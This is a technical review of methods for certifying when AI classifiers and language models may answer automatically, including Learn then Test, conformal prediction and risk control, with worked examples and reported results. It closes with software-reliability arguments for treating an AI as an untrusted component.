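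In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) introduced the term "selective classification" and studied the trade-off between risk and coverage. They assumed that at least one model in the family they considered labels every case correctly. A system can then avoid all errors by answering only when all the models that fit the training data agree, since one of them must be right. Few language tasks meet this condition, because people disagree about labels and no available model is perfect.

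By then some researchers had also changed the goal. Chow's approach minimizes total cost, so the operator has to assign a cost to each error. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) contrasts this with a model in which the operator limits selective risk and maximizes coverage within that limit. Geifman and El-Yaniv prefer the second approach in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) because costs are often hard to state. Their example is a self-driving car that hands control back to the driver, where it is unclear what cost to assign to a mistake or to an unnecessary handover.

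Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, *selection with guaranteed risk*, sorts the labelled cases by confidence and searches for a threshold by repeatedly halving the range. At each step it counts the errors among the accepted cases and calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. If the bound is below the target, the search moves to a lower threshold, and otherwise it moves to a higher one. With 3,000 cases the search takes 12 steps. Any step could give a misleading result, so the algorithm divides the permitted failure probability among them, and an overall 5% becomes 0.42% per step. The guarantee holds however poor the confidence score is, although a poor score reduces the number of cases the system can accept.

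Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on image classifiers, with a failure probability of 0.1%. The lowest target error rate they tried was 1%. In the table, "top five" means an answer counts as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses.

| Image task | Target error rate | Coverage on test images | Error rate on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 categories | 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
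| CIFAR-100, 100 categories | 2% | 21.3% | 1.87% |
| ImageNet, top five | 1% | 38.1% | 0.85% |
| ImageNet, best guess only | 2% | 25.9% | 1.64% |

The algorithm met its error target in all four rows, but coverage depended heavily on how hard the task was. Relaxing the ImageNet top-five error target from 1% to 2% raised coverage from 38% to 59%.

### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treated the choice of a threshold as a series of statistical tests. Their method covers many kinds of setting and many kinds of error. For a confidence threshold, it works like this:

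1. Choose a target error rate α and a failure probability δ. Without looking at the labelled cases, list the candidate thresholds from the highest to the lowest.
2. For each threshold, count the accepted cases, n, and the errors among them, k.
3. Skip any threshold that accepts too few cases to pass even with no errors, which happens when (1 − α)^n is greater than δ. With a target of 1% and a failure probability of 5%, a threshold needs at least 299 accepted cases.
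4. Calculate the p-value, which is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors in n cases if the true error rate were exactly α:

   p = sum over i from 0 to k of C(n, i) × α^i × (1 − α)^(n − i)

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from n.
5. If p is at most δ, certify the threshold and go on to the next one. Stop at the first threshold that fails, and use the last one that passed. If none passed, send every case to a person.

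A small p-value means that so few errors would be unlikely if the threshold missed the target.

Suppose a company has 3,000 labelled customer messages, a target of 1% and a failure probability of 5%.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 250 | 0 | 0% | 0.08 | skip |
| 0.99 | 1,200 | 4 | 0.33% | 0.007 | pass |
| 0.97 | 1,800 | 10 | 0.56% | 0.03 | pass |
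| 0.95 | 2,100 | 16 | 0.76% | 0.16 | stop |

The company uses a threshold of 0.97, which accepts 60% of its messages. If it had gone by the observed error rate alone, it would have chosen 0.95 and accepted 70%, since the observed rate at 0.95 was 0.76%, also below the target. But if the true error rate at 0.95 were exactly 1%, about one sample in six would still contain 16 or fewer errors. The 0.95 threshold would have passed only with 13 or fewer errors.

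The 0.97 threshold passed with ten errors, the most the test allowed. An eleventh would have raised its p-value to 0.054, and the company would have had to use 0.99 and accept only 40% of its messages. A single wrong label can therefore change coverage by 20 percentage points, so it is worth checking the labels of the apparent errors, and of some apparent successes, before running the test.

### Why testing in a fixed order needs no correction

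Testing many thresholds normally raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. If 20 thresholds all miss the target and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 thresholds would need a p-value of 0.0025 or less. Even the 0.99 threshold in the example would then fail.

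Learn then Test avoids this correction by testing the thresholds in order and stopping at the first failure. Call a threshold bad if its true error rate exceeds the target. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes its test, because a failure ends the search. That threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance of certifying any bad threshold is also at most 5%, however long the list is.

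*Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) uses the same reasoning to decide how many items to recommend. The procedure starts with very short lists, which are safe, and lengthens them until the test fails.

With a 1% target error rate and a 5% failure probability, Learn then Test allows up to six errors among 1,200 accepted cases. Selection with guaranteed risk allows only three, because it divides the 5% among 12 steps when there are 3,000 labelled cases.

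The argument only works if the operator fixes the order, and everything else about the system, before seeing the results. If a company fails to certify one model, rewrites the prompt and tries again on the same labelled cases, it gives itself another 5% chance of being wrong. To keep the original guarantee, it must either get new labels for the second attempt or divide the 5% between the two attempts from the start.

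Stopping early can also miss a lower threshold that would pass. Suppose that lowering the threshold in the example to 0.90 would add 400 right answers and no errors. The p-value for 16 errors in 2,500 cases is about 0.04, low enough to pass, but the procedure has already stopped at 0.95. Brom and Li tested a rule that continues past failed thresholds and selects the lowest one that passes, using a Bayesian bound on accuracy instead of the p-value. It automated more decisions on average than Learn then Test in 128 of 190 evaluations and fewer in none. However, the rule has no formal guarantee. It clearly exceeded the permitted failure rate in one evaluation and may have done so in six others.

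### What the two percentages mean

In the example, the 1% is a limit on the error rate among accepted messages, and the 5% is the chance that an unlucky labelled sample leads the company to choose a threshold that breaks that limit. If 100 companies each labelled their own sample of the same kind of messages, no more than about five should choose a threshold with a true error rate above 1%. A company could not tell from its own sample whether it had chosen such a threshold.

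The guarantee covers the average over all accepted cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that the errors may all fall in one subset, such as one category of answer or one group of people. If 2% of the accepted messages are in Spanish and a quarter of those go to the wrong department, they add only 0.5 percentage points to the overall error rate, so the company can still meet its 1% target. The guarantee also depends on future cases coming from the same source as the labelled ones.

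### Certified thresholds against observed error rates

Brom and Li compared Learn then Test with the simpler practice of taking the lowest threshold whose observed error rate meets the target. To know the true error rate at each threshold, they treated a set of cases, usually 2,000, as the entire population. They drew a labelled sample from it, often of 1,000 cases, chose a threshold on that sample and checked the threshold's error rate on the whole set. They repeated this 2,000 to 10,000 times for each combination of model, dataset and target, which they call an evaluation. A method failed an evaluation if the true error rate exceeded the target in clearly more than 5% of the samples.

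Thresholds chosen by observed error rate violated the guarantee in 147 of 190 evaluations, while those chosen by Learn then Test violated it in none. Choosing by observed error rate missed the target in an average of 29% of samples for Jev and 48% for the released versions of Laya, compared with 1.2% and 1.0% for Learn then Test.

These failure rates are near one half because the observed-rate method lowers the threshold until the observed error rate only just meets the target. The true error rate is then also close to the target, and about as likely to be above it as below. When it is above, the excess is often small. An operator aiming for 1% may accept 1.2%, but one who has promised 1% to a regulator or a customer will break that promise about half the time.

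Learn then Test's clean record is partly due to trials in which it certified no threshold. Every case then goes to a person, and Brom and Li count the guarantee as met. With only 250 labelled cases and a 1% target, no method that required statistical evidence certified a threshold for any model. The observed-rate method still chose thresholds, and they missed the target in 50 to 65% of trials.

### The price in automatic decisions

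The table shows the average number of automatic decisions per 1,000 requests at a 1% target, using 1,000 labelled cases.

| Model and language | Observed error rate | Learn then Test | Selection with guaranteed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, multilingual, fine-tuned, Portuguese | 953 | 851 | 776 |
| Jev, English | 880 | 447 | 128 |
| Jev, Portuguese | 848 | 338 | 156 |
| Laya, English version, English | 503 | 56 | 1 |

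For Jev in Portuguese, certification removed three fifths of the automatic decisions, but it also cut the share of samples that led to a threshold with an error rate above 1% from 39% to 1.4%. At a 5% target, certification removed very few automatic decisions, leaving 974 instead of 993.

Rounding partly explains why Jev's losses are so large. Of 1,000 Portuguese answers, 728 had a reported probability of 1.00, and four of those were wrong. No threshold can be stricter than 1.00, and with 728 accepted cases the test allows only two errors. If a sample contains a third, Learn then Test stops at once and certifies nothing. The average of 338 therefore includes samples where Jev can decide nearly three quarters of the requests or more and samples where it can decide none. Four errors in 728 is a rate of 0.55%, so Learn then Test would probably certify the threshold with a larger labelled sample.

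Whether the stricter Bayesian rule is worth the extra reviews depends on how much an error costs. Brom and Li calculated that, compared with the observed-rate method, their rule required about 14 extra reviews for each error it avoided with the fine-tuned Laya, and 78 to 92 with Jev. If a misrouted message costs a company as much as 20 reviews, it should use the Bayesian rule with Laya but not with Jev.

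No method of choosing a threshold can make the answers more accurate. Brom and Li prove that the information in the input limits how accurate any model can be. If a customer writes only "please fix this" and half of such messages belong to billing, no model can route them with 99% accuracy. An operator who can't certify a useful threshold has to get a better model, collect more information about each case or ask a coarser question.

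### Binary decisions with a risk budget

*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) studies systems that cannot pass doubtful cases to a person. A content filter must allow or block each message, so it blocks when in doubt. The error that matters is the share of allowed messages that are harmful. The paper also covers detecting attacks on AI agents and removing irrelevant documents from search results, with six datasets and 47 combinations of model and dataset in all.

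The study compared three ways of choosing a threshold. The first uses the model's scores directly, so with a 5% limit it allows every message with a reported probability of harm below 5%. The second uses the observed error rate on labelled cases. The third is Learn then Test with a failure probability of 10%. The limits tested ranged from 5% to 50%, so the strictest was five times the loosest level considered in this report.

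Trusting the scores led to an error rate above the limit in 42% of the settings where an error rate could be measured. Using the observed error rate did so in 52%, and Learn then Test did so in 7.8%. The test sets had 250 to 1,050 cases, so some of the smaller excesses may be due to chance.

With a 15% limit on the error rate, trusting Jev's scores gave error rates of 3% to 11% on three datasets and 21% to 33% on the other three, which is evidence against relying on calibration alone. Learn then Test certified a threshold for Jev on five of the six datasets. The error rate stayed within the limit on four of those and was 16.6% on the fifth.

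Certification can also increase automation. On one moderation dataset, taking Jev's scores at face value under the 15% error limit allowed only 69% of the harmless messages, with an error rate of 3.3%. Learn then Test found a more permissive threshold that allowed 97%, with an error rate of 12.8%. When a model's scores are too cautious, trusting them leaves part of the accepted error rate unused, and labelled cases can show how much.

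Strict limits were much harder to certify. Learn then Test found a threshold for 36 of the 47 combinations at a 50% limit, but for only ten at a 5% limit. All ten stayed within the limit on the test data. The observed-rate method found a threshold for 23 combinations at the 5% limit, but 19 of them exceeded the limit.

Fine-tuning helped more than any change to the threshold rule. Across all the limits, Messoudi and Mansar could certify Kev, a small open model, in 13 of 36 settings as released and in 31 after fine-tuning it on about 10,000 labelled examples. The fine-tuning took 37 minutes on one graphics card, not counting the time spent labelling the examples.

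*When to Forget* (2026) uses the same kind of test to choose a policy for changing what a long-running AI agent keeps in its context. It limits each of two kinds of error to 20%. If no policy passes, the agent leaves its context unchanged.

### Selective question answering

Certification also works when a model writes its own answer. Earlier work used conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers that is likely to include a right one, but many applications need a single answer or none. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) certifies a threshold for single answers. It measures uncertainty by how widely the model spreads its probability over the options or, for open questions, by how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. It calculates an upper bound on the true error rate at each threshold, then chooses the most permissive threshold for which that bound, and the bound at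 every stricter threshold, is within the target, which is another form of the stopping rule in Learn then Test.

Wang and colleagues tested COIN on common-sense questions, trivia and questions about images, with a failure probability of 5%. They report results for one 14-billion-parameter model at target error rates from 15% to 23%. At the 15% target, the average error rate was 14.2% on the common-sense questions and 12.6% on trivia. On the common-sense questions, COIN kept 85% of the model's correct answers, while an earlier method based on conformal prediction kept 49%.

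Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, accept a weaker guarantee in order to keep more answers. Their method is guaranteed to meet the target error rate only in the limit, as the labelled sample grows, and not for a sample of any particular size. At a 15% target, its error rate averaged 14.3% on questions about a conversation, where it kept 46% of the answers, and 13.8% on medical exam questions, where it kept 59%. Those shares were 6 to 7 percentage points higher than those of a method with a cautious bound. An operator with a few hundred labels and a strict limit needs a guarantee that holds for a sample of that size.

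Free-form answers also make the labels less reliable. COIN counts an answer to an open question as right if a program scores its similarity to a reference answer at 0.7 or higher. The program will pass some wrong answers and fail some right ones. A few such mistakes matter little at a 15% target, but at a 1% target, a program that mislabels 1% of answers can make as many mistakes as the model is allowed.

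## What conformal guarantees do and do not promise

Conformal prediction also turns labelled cases into a guarantee, without assuming that the model's probabilities are accurate. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing it in the late 1990s, and researchers have since adapted it to language models in several ways. Each version limits a different kind of error, and most do not limit selective risk. An operator who buys a system with "at most 1% errors" therefore needs to know which kind of error the limit covers.

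### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction, the most common version, returns a set of answers instead of a single one. Suppose a company wants the set to contain the right department for at least 90% of its messages.

1. Collect n labelled messages that played no part in training the model. For each one, calculate 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right department. This is the message's *nonconformity score*, and it is high when the model gave the right answer a low probability.
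2. Choose the permitted miss rate α, here 0.1, and calculate k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.
3. Sort the n nonconformity scores from lowest to highest and take the kth as the cutoff, q.
4. For a new message, put every department with a probability of at least 1 − q into the set.

With 99 labelled messages, k is 90. If the 90th lowest score is 0.92, the set includes every department with a probability of 0.08 or more. If a message has probabilities of 0.80 for billing, 0.12 for technical support, 0.05 for sales and 0.03 for returns, its set contains billing and technical support.

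The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the labelled cases and the new case would not change their joint distribution. The new message has a nonconformity score that nobody knows yet. Under exchangeability, that score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when grouped with the 99 known scores. The set contains the right department whenever the new score is among the lowest 90, so the probability is 90/100. In general, the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and, if no scores tie, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

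This argument holds for any model. Set coverage, the chance that the set contains the right answer, is as high for a bad model as for a good one, but the bad model produces larger sets.

### A set does not choose an action

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) tested this on exam questions with two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Jais-7B. Qwen's raw probabilities were badly overconfident. It gave a confidence above 0.99 to 69% of the English questions but got only 66% of those right. Set coverage was still within 0.6 percentage points of its target in all 24 settings. The table describes the sets at a 90% target after temperature scaling.

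| Model and language | Accuracy | Average share of the options in the set | Sets with one option | Sets with every option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56% | 63% | 23% | 25% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43% | 78% | 5% | 40% |
| Jais, English | 37% | 86% | 1% | 55% |
| Jais, Arabic | 31% | 89% | 0.2% | 67% |

Someone picking options at random would need to include 90% of them to reach the same coverage, so the Jais sets for Arabic questions carry almost no information. A more accurate model would produce smaller sets with the same guarantee.

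Even a small set may leave the decision open. A clerk might welcome a shortlist of two departments, but a program has to send the message to one of them. The guarantee does not cover the obvious rule, which is to act when the set has a single option and pass the other cases to a person. Out of 1,000 English questions, Qwen's sets would miss the right answer about 100 times, and about 234 sets would contain one option. All 100 misses could fall among those 234 with set coverage still at 90%, and the error rate on the questions the system answers alone would then be 43%. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) also warn in *Conformal Alignment* that set coverage does not carry over to cases the operator has selected.

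Qwen's actual error rate on those questions was probably much lower than 43%. On the 20% of English questions where it was most confident, it got 9.8% wrong. But that figure comes from counting errors among accepted answers, so the conformal guarantee gives it no further support.

### What happens at a miss rate of 0.1%

The formula for k sets a minimum number of labelled cases. With 500 cases and a miss rate of 0.1%, k is 0.999 × 501, which rounds up to 501. There is no 501st score, so the method sets the cutoff to infinity and every set contains every option. At this miss rate, the method needs at least 999 cases to exclude any option.

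With exactly 999 cases, the cutoff is the highest nonconformity score in the sample, so it depends on a single case, which may well be mislabelled. Rounding can also make the sets useless. If a service reports probabilities to two decimals and gives the right option 0.00 in one of the 999 cases, the cutoff becomes 1 and every set includes every option.

The 0.1% is also an average over calibration samples. If many companies each labelled 999 messages, their true miss rates would average 0.1%, but some would be well above it. A company's miss rate exceeds x only if none of its 999 messages came from the worst-scoring fraction x of all messages, which has probability (1 − x)^999. So 37% of the companies would have miss rates above the 0.1% target, and 5% would have miss rates above 0.3%.

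| Target miss rate | Fewest labelled cases | True miss rate that one sample in twenty exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 3.0% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.30% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 0.030% |

Learn then Test has a separate failure probability that limits the risk from an unlucky calibration sample. Split conformal prediction has no such setting. Its guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples, so an operator with one system and one calibration sample can have a higher error rate than the guarantee states.

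### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method from missed answers to other kinds of loss. The loss can be any number up to a maximum B, provided that it never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. The operator picks the least strict threshold at which

(total loss on the n labelled cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra B is the largest loss the next case could have. Including it keeps the expected loss on a new case at or below α. If the loss is 1 when a set misses the right answer and 0 otherwise, the method is the same as split conformal prediction. With 999 labelled cases, it then allows at most nine errors in the sample when α is 1%, and none when α is 0.1%.

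One test used Natural Questions, a collection of real questions people asked Google. The system returned several candidate answers, and the loss was 1 minus the best word overlap between any candidate and a reference answer. With 2,500 labelled questions and a limit of 0.3, the loss averaged 0.2996 over 1,000 random splits of the data, just under the limit. Because only the best candidate counted, a set could contain one good answer and a dozen bad ones without any loss.

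Selective risk breaks the rule that the loss must never rise as the threshold gets stricter. If a system accepts 1,000 answers with five errors and a stricter threshold removes 500 correct ones, selective risk rises from 0.5% to 1%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their procedure can miss its target by any amount when the loss can rise this way. They suggest replacing each case's loss with the highest value it reaches at any stricter threshold, which restores the guarantee but can make the method very cautious. Doing the same to the average loss is less cautious, but that guarantee holds only in the limit of a very large sample, as *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also notes.

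*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) deals with selective risk directly, and its guarantee depends on how stable the threshold is. Let K be the largest number of places the threshold moves in the confidence ranking when any one case is removed and the threshold is chosen again. The guarantee carries a penalty of about 2 × (average K)/(n + 1), where n is the number of cases, and this penalty has to fit inside the target error rate. If K averages 5, the penalty with 999 cases is 1%, and reducing it to a target of 0.1% takes about 10,000 cases. K is small for a model that ranks its answers well, because the error rate then passes through the target quickly as the threshold falls. Learn then Test avoids the problem by testing each threshold separately.

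### Abstention and the errors among given answers

One simple loss does meet the rule. It is 1 when the system answers incorrectly and 0 when it answers correctly or abstains. A stricter threshold can only turn answers into abstentions, so it never raises the loss.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) applied conformal risk control to this loss with Google's Gemini Pro. The model answered each question, generated ten more answers, and was then asked how many of the ten agreed with the first. The system abstained if too few agreed. On trivia questions, with 800 labelled cases and a 10% limit on wrong answers as a share of all questions, it answered 7.1% of questions wrongly. But it abstained on 65.3%, so about 20% of the answers it gave were wrong. When the confidence score was instead the probability of the answer,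 about 14% of the answers given were wrong.

The gap grows as coverage falls. A limit of 1% permits 100 wrong answers in 10,000 messages. If the system accepts only 500 of those messages, a coverage of 5%, all 100 errors can be among them, for a selective risk of 20%. To keep selective risk at 1% with that coverage, the operator would have to set the limit at 0.05%, which takes at least 1,999 labelled cases.

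Counting errors over all cases is reasonable for a company that pays a fixed amount for each misrouted message and wants to cap its total bill, but it is the wrong measure for prescription renewals. A patient whose renewal the AI has approved wants to know how often approved renewals are wrong. The error rate over all cases can be low even when approved renewals are often wrong, because it also counts the patients the AI passed to a physician.

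With very few labelled cases, the method abstains on every question. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues found this at a limit of 5% with 10 or 15 labelled cases. Even with no errors among 15 cases, the formula gives 1/16, or 6.25%, which is over the limit.

Their labels also had errors. In one dataset of questions about people's schedules, the answers were often long, and the model judged whether its own answer matched the reference. After tuning, its judgement still disagreed with a manual check in 4 of 100 cases. They calculated that the true error rate could be 5 percentage points higher than the measured one, a gap as large as the strictest error limit they tested.

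### Removing doubtful claims from a text

A long answer is rarely entirely wrong, so rejecting all of it can discard correct claims. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) remove only the doubtful claims. GPT-4 writes a text, such as a short biography, and a second prompt splits it into separate claims. They then generate five more versions of the text and count how many contain each claim. Claims whose count falls below a threshold are removed, and GPT-4 combines the rest into a new text.

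To set the threshold, the researchers labelled whether the reference material supported each claim in a sample of texts. For each text, they found the lowest threshold such that, at that threshold and every higher one, all the remaining claims were supported. They used these thresholds as the nonconformity scores in split conformal prediction. The method limits the probability that the final text contains any claim that the reference material does not support.

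With an error limit of 20%, the share of biographies without a false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, and the texts kept about half of their claims. In the biography of a Canadian journalist, for example, the method removed his date of birth and a statement about award nominations but kept his newspaper career. The tests used only 50 texts per dataset, half for calibration in each trial. With 25 calibration texts, the method cannot guarantee an error rate below 1/26, or about 4%. The share of fully correct texts varied between calibration samples with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, so a system set to produce 80% correct texts could easily produce only 70%.

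The guarantee does not cover omissions. An empty text contains no false claims, so it counts as correct. If the method deletes the warning about alcohol from a medicine's instructions, everything left may be true and a patient may still come to harm. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) describes the method as comparing each claim separately with the reference. The method can therefore delete one step of a calculation and keep a later step that depends on it.

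### Selecting outputs with a bound on the false share

*Conformal Alignment*, by Gui and colleagues, presents the conformal method closest to selective risk. The method accepts some outputs from a batch and limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of bad outputs among those accepted.

Part of the labelled data goes into training a small model that predicts whether an output is good, from features such as the language model's own rating and the agreement between repeated answers. The rest is for calibration. Each new output gets a p-value:

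p = (1 + number of bad calibration outputs that score at least as high) / (number of calibration outputs + 1)

A low p-value means that few bad calibration outputs score as high as the new output. The method sorts the p-values of the m new outputs from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most α × k/m, and accepts the first k outputs. Suppose there are 999 calibration outputs, 500 new outputs and a limit α of 5%. To accept 200 outputs, the 200th p-value must be at most 0.02, so at most 19 bad calibration outputs can score at least as high as the last output accepted. Those 19 are about 2% of the calibration outputs, and the 200 accepted outputs are 40% of the new ones. Dividing 2% by 40% gives a false share of about 5% among the accepted outputs.

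On trivia questions with a limit of 5%, the method accepted about half of the right answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat and almost none from the weaker OPT-13B. Gui and colleagues also tried accepting every answer that the language model itself rated at least 95% likely to be true, with corresponding thresholds for other limits. That rule exceeded the limits and accepted fewer of the right answers.

This guarantee limits the average false share across batches, and a batch in which the system accepts nothing counts as zero. A system could accept nothing in nine batches out of ten, get half of the accepted outputs wrong in the tenth, and still have an average false share of 5%. This matters little if the system accepts many outputs in every batch, but at very strict limits it often accepts none. The lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration outputs. At a limit of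 0.1%, accepting half of a batch therefore requires at least 1,999 calibration outputs, even if no bad calibration output scores high.

The definition of a bad output also matters. In one test on chest X-ray reports, a report counted as good if it agreed with the radiologist's on at least 12 of 14 findings. A 1% limit on bad reports would still allow any number of reports with two wrong findings, one of which could be a missed tumour.

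### Guarantees for groups and for individuals

Like the guarantee on a certified threshold, all these guarantees are averages over cases, so they can hold even when one group has many errors. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient the range by which a drug should lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25.

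Each patient would prefer a guarantee for people exactly like them. Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can provide this for every possible distribution of the data. If the inputs are continuous measurements, no future patient exactly matches a past one, so the data cannot rule out that outcomes for a new patient's exact age, weight and history differ from those of similar patients. A method whose guarantee holds in all such situations must give ranges of infinite average length at almost every input. The theorem does not strictly apply to text, which is not continuous, but long messages almost never repeat word for word, so the practical difficulty is the same.

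Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, which must hold for every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, however the group is defined. One crude way to keep the miss rate in each group to at most α is to lower the overall miss rate to α × δ, which works even if all the misses fall in one group of that size. For example, a 5% miss rate in every group of at least 10% requires an overall rate of 0.5%. They proved that no distribution-free method can do substantially better. An operator who wants a 1% miss rate in every group with at least 1% of the cases therefore needs an overall rate of 0.01%, which requires at least 9,999 labelled cases and very large prediction sets.

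Barber and colleagues show that guarantees can hold for a restricted family of groups named in advance, such as patients who resemble one another by some fixed measure. The simplest approach is to calibrate separately for each language, customer type or kind of decision. The operator can then give each group its own threshold, or use the strictest one for every group if a stricter threshold never increases the loss.

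Calibrating separately for each group takes many more labels. A miss rate of 0.1% in each of 20 languages needs 20 × 999 = 19,980 labelled cases, and if a language accounts for 1% of messages, collecting its 999 cases takes about 100,000 messages. The operator also has to think of the right groups. Calibrating by language will not protect young patients, and nobody may notice that they need protection until someone counts the errors on their messages.

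### When a target is out of reach

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, examines when conformal guarantees can work for structured outputs, such as names extracted from a news story or the fields of a form. Kotte calls the method conformal risk control, but it tests thresholds in order and stops at the first failure, as Learn then Test does. It therefore limits selective risk, allowing a 10% probability that the limit fails.

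If a model's average error μ is above the target α, the system must abstain on at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the cases. The reasoning is short. At best, every output the system rejects is completely wrong. If 24% of the outputs are wrong and the target is 10%, rejecting 15.6% leaves 8.4 errors among 84.4 outputs, which just meets the target. No confidence score or amount of labelled data can reduce the 15.6%. The one way to lower it is to use a model that makes fewer errors.

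When the target error rate is very low, the minimum abstention rate is close to the model's own error rate. A model that is wrong 5% of the time must abstain on at least 4.9% of cases to reach a 0.1% error rate. Most operators would gladly accept that, but real systems have to abstain far more often because their confidence scores don't fully separate right answers from wrong ones. The formula can therefore quickly rule out a hopeless project, but it can't show that a strict target is feasible.

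Kotte tested six open-weight models on eight datasets with up to six confidence scores each, at error targets from 5% to 20%. The best of three statistical bounds certified 80 of the 716 combinations, or 11%, and all 80 met their targets on the test data. Filling in the fields of a structured record was the easy task, with an average error of 3.3%. At a 10% target, almost no combinations passed in the other tasks, which were extracting names, answering questions and choosing categories.

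An operator can also fail to certify a good system by choosing a bound that suits looser targets. Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest of the three bounds, certified 51 combinations. It adds to the observed error rate a margin that depends only on the number of accepted answers. At a 1% target, the margin alone is too large until there are about 15,000 accepted answers, even if none are wrong. The exact binomial test from Learn then Test needs only 230 error-free answers at the same failure probability.

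When Kotte used thresholds from one dataset on another, the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 trials. The average error on the new datasets was at least 40%, so the system would have had to abstain on at least a third of the cases to meet the target.

Kotte also tried to improve the ranking by combining several confidence scores into one. The combined score separated right from wrong outputs slightly better in 23 of 34 cases, but it did not certify any model-dataset pair that one of the original scores had failed to certify.

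## The case for requiring evidence beyond the model's confidence

Combining several confidence scores helps little if they are all high on the same wrong answers. Engineers who certify aircraft controls and reactor protection systems have long faced a similar problem. Many of them hold that when nobody fully understands how a system works, neither a score nor any practical amount of testing can establish that its error rate is very low. They also want limits on where the system may act and separate checks that can stop its mistakes.

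### How long a test would have to run

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes this argument for flight software. It starts from the requirement that a life-critical system have a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. Software doesn't wear out, and a program's output for each input is either right or wrong, so its failures look random only because the inputs arrive unpredictably. If a program fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

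Testers who can't rely on knowledge of a program's internal structure have to run the program and wait for it to fail. If the probability of failure is one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, the average wait is ten billion hours. Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough.

| Copies under test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
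| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Fixing bugs during testing doesn't make the test practical, because the common faults show up early and the rare ones that remain take much longer to find. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years.

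Redundancy looks more promising. Three teams each write a version of the program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, the chance of a system failure within an hour is about one in 100 million. If the failures are not independent, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

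Testing can't establish independence at these levels either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in ten million hours, far more often than they would if they were independent. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that the versions were independent. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs, but the versions failed together much more often than independent programs would.

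### What a clean record is worth

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how far an observer should trust a system that has never failed. Suppose the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure. The probability of another t hours without a failure is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 99% chance of running for the next ten hours without one, a 50% chance for the next 1,000 and a 0.1% chance for the next million. Similarly, after 1,000 correct decisions in a row, there is about an even chance of at least one error in the next 1,000.

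The observer can conclude more from the same test only if they already have good reason to trust the system. Littlewood and Strigini found the usual reasons weak. If a development method has produced ten good systems out of ten, an observer who began with no opinion should give the next one an 11/12 (92%) chance of being good. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may not describe the world correctly. Combining such evidence helps, but not enough to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

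One proposal is to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be that reliable. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry never allowed a claim that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reliability. One in 10,000 is 0.01%, the strictest error rate considered here, so an operator who relies on a confidence threshold to achieve it assumes a language model is as reliable as the guidelines allowed anyone to assume reactor software was.

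### Limits, guards and assurance cases

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets out the classical principles for risky computer systems and applies them to machine learning. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues against relying on the model itself, mainly because engineers can't analyse a trained network as they would a conventional program, and tests cover only a small fraction of the inputs it may receive. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) concludes that engineers should treat the AI as an untrusted component and check it from outside while it runs.

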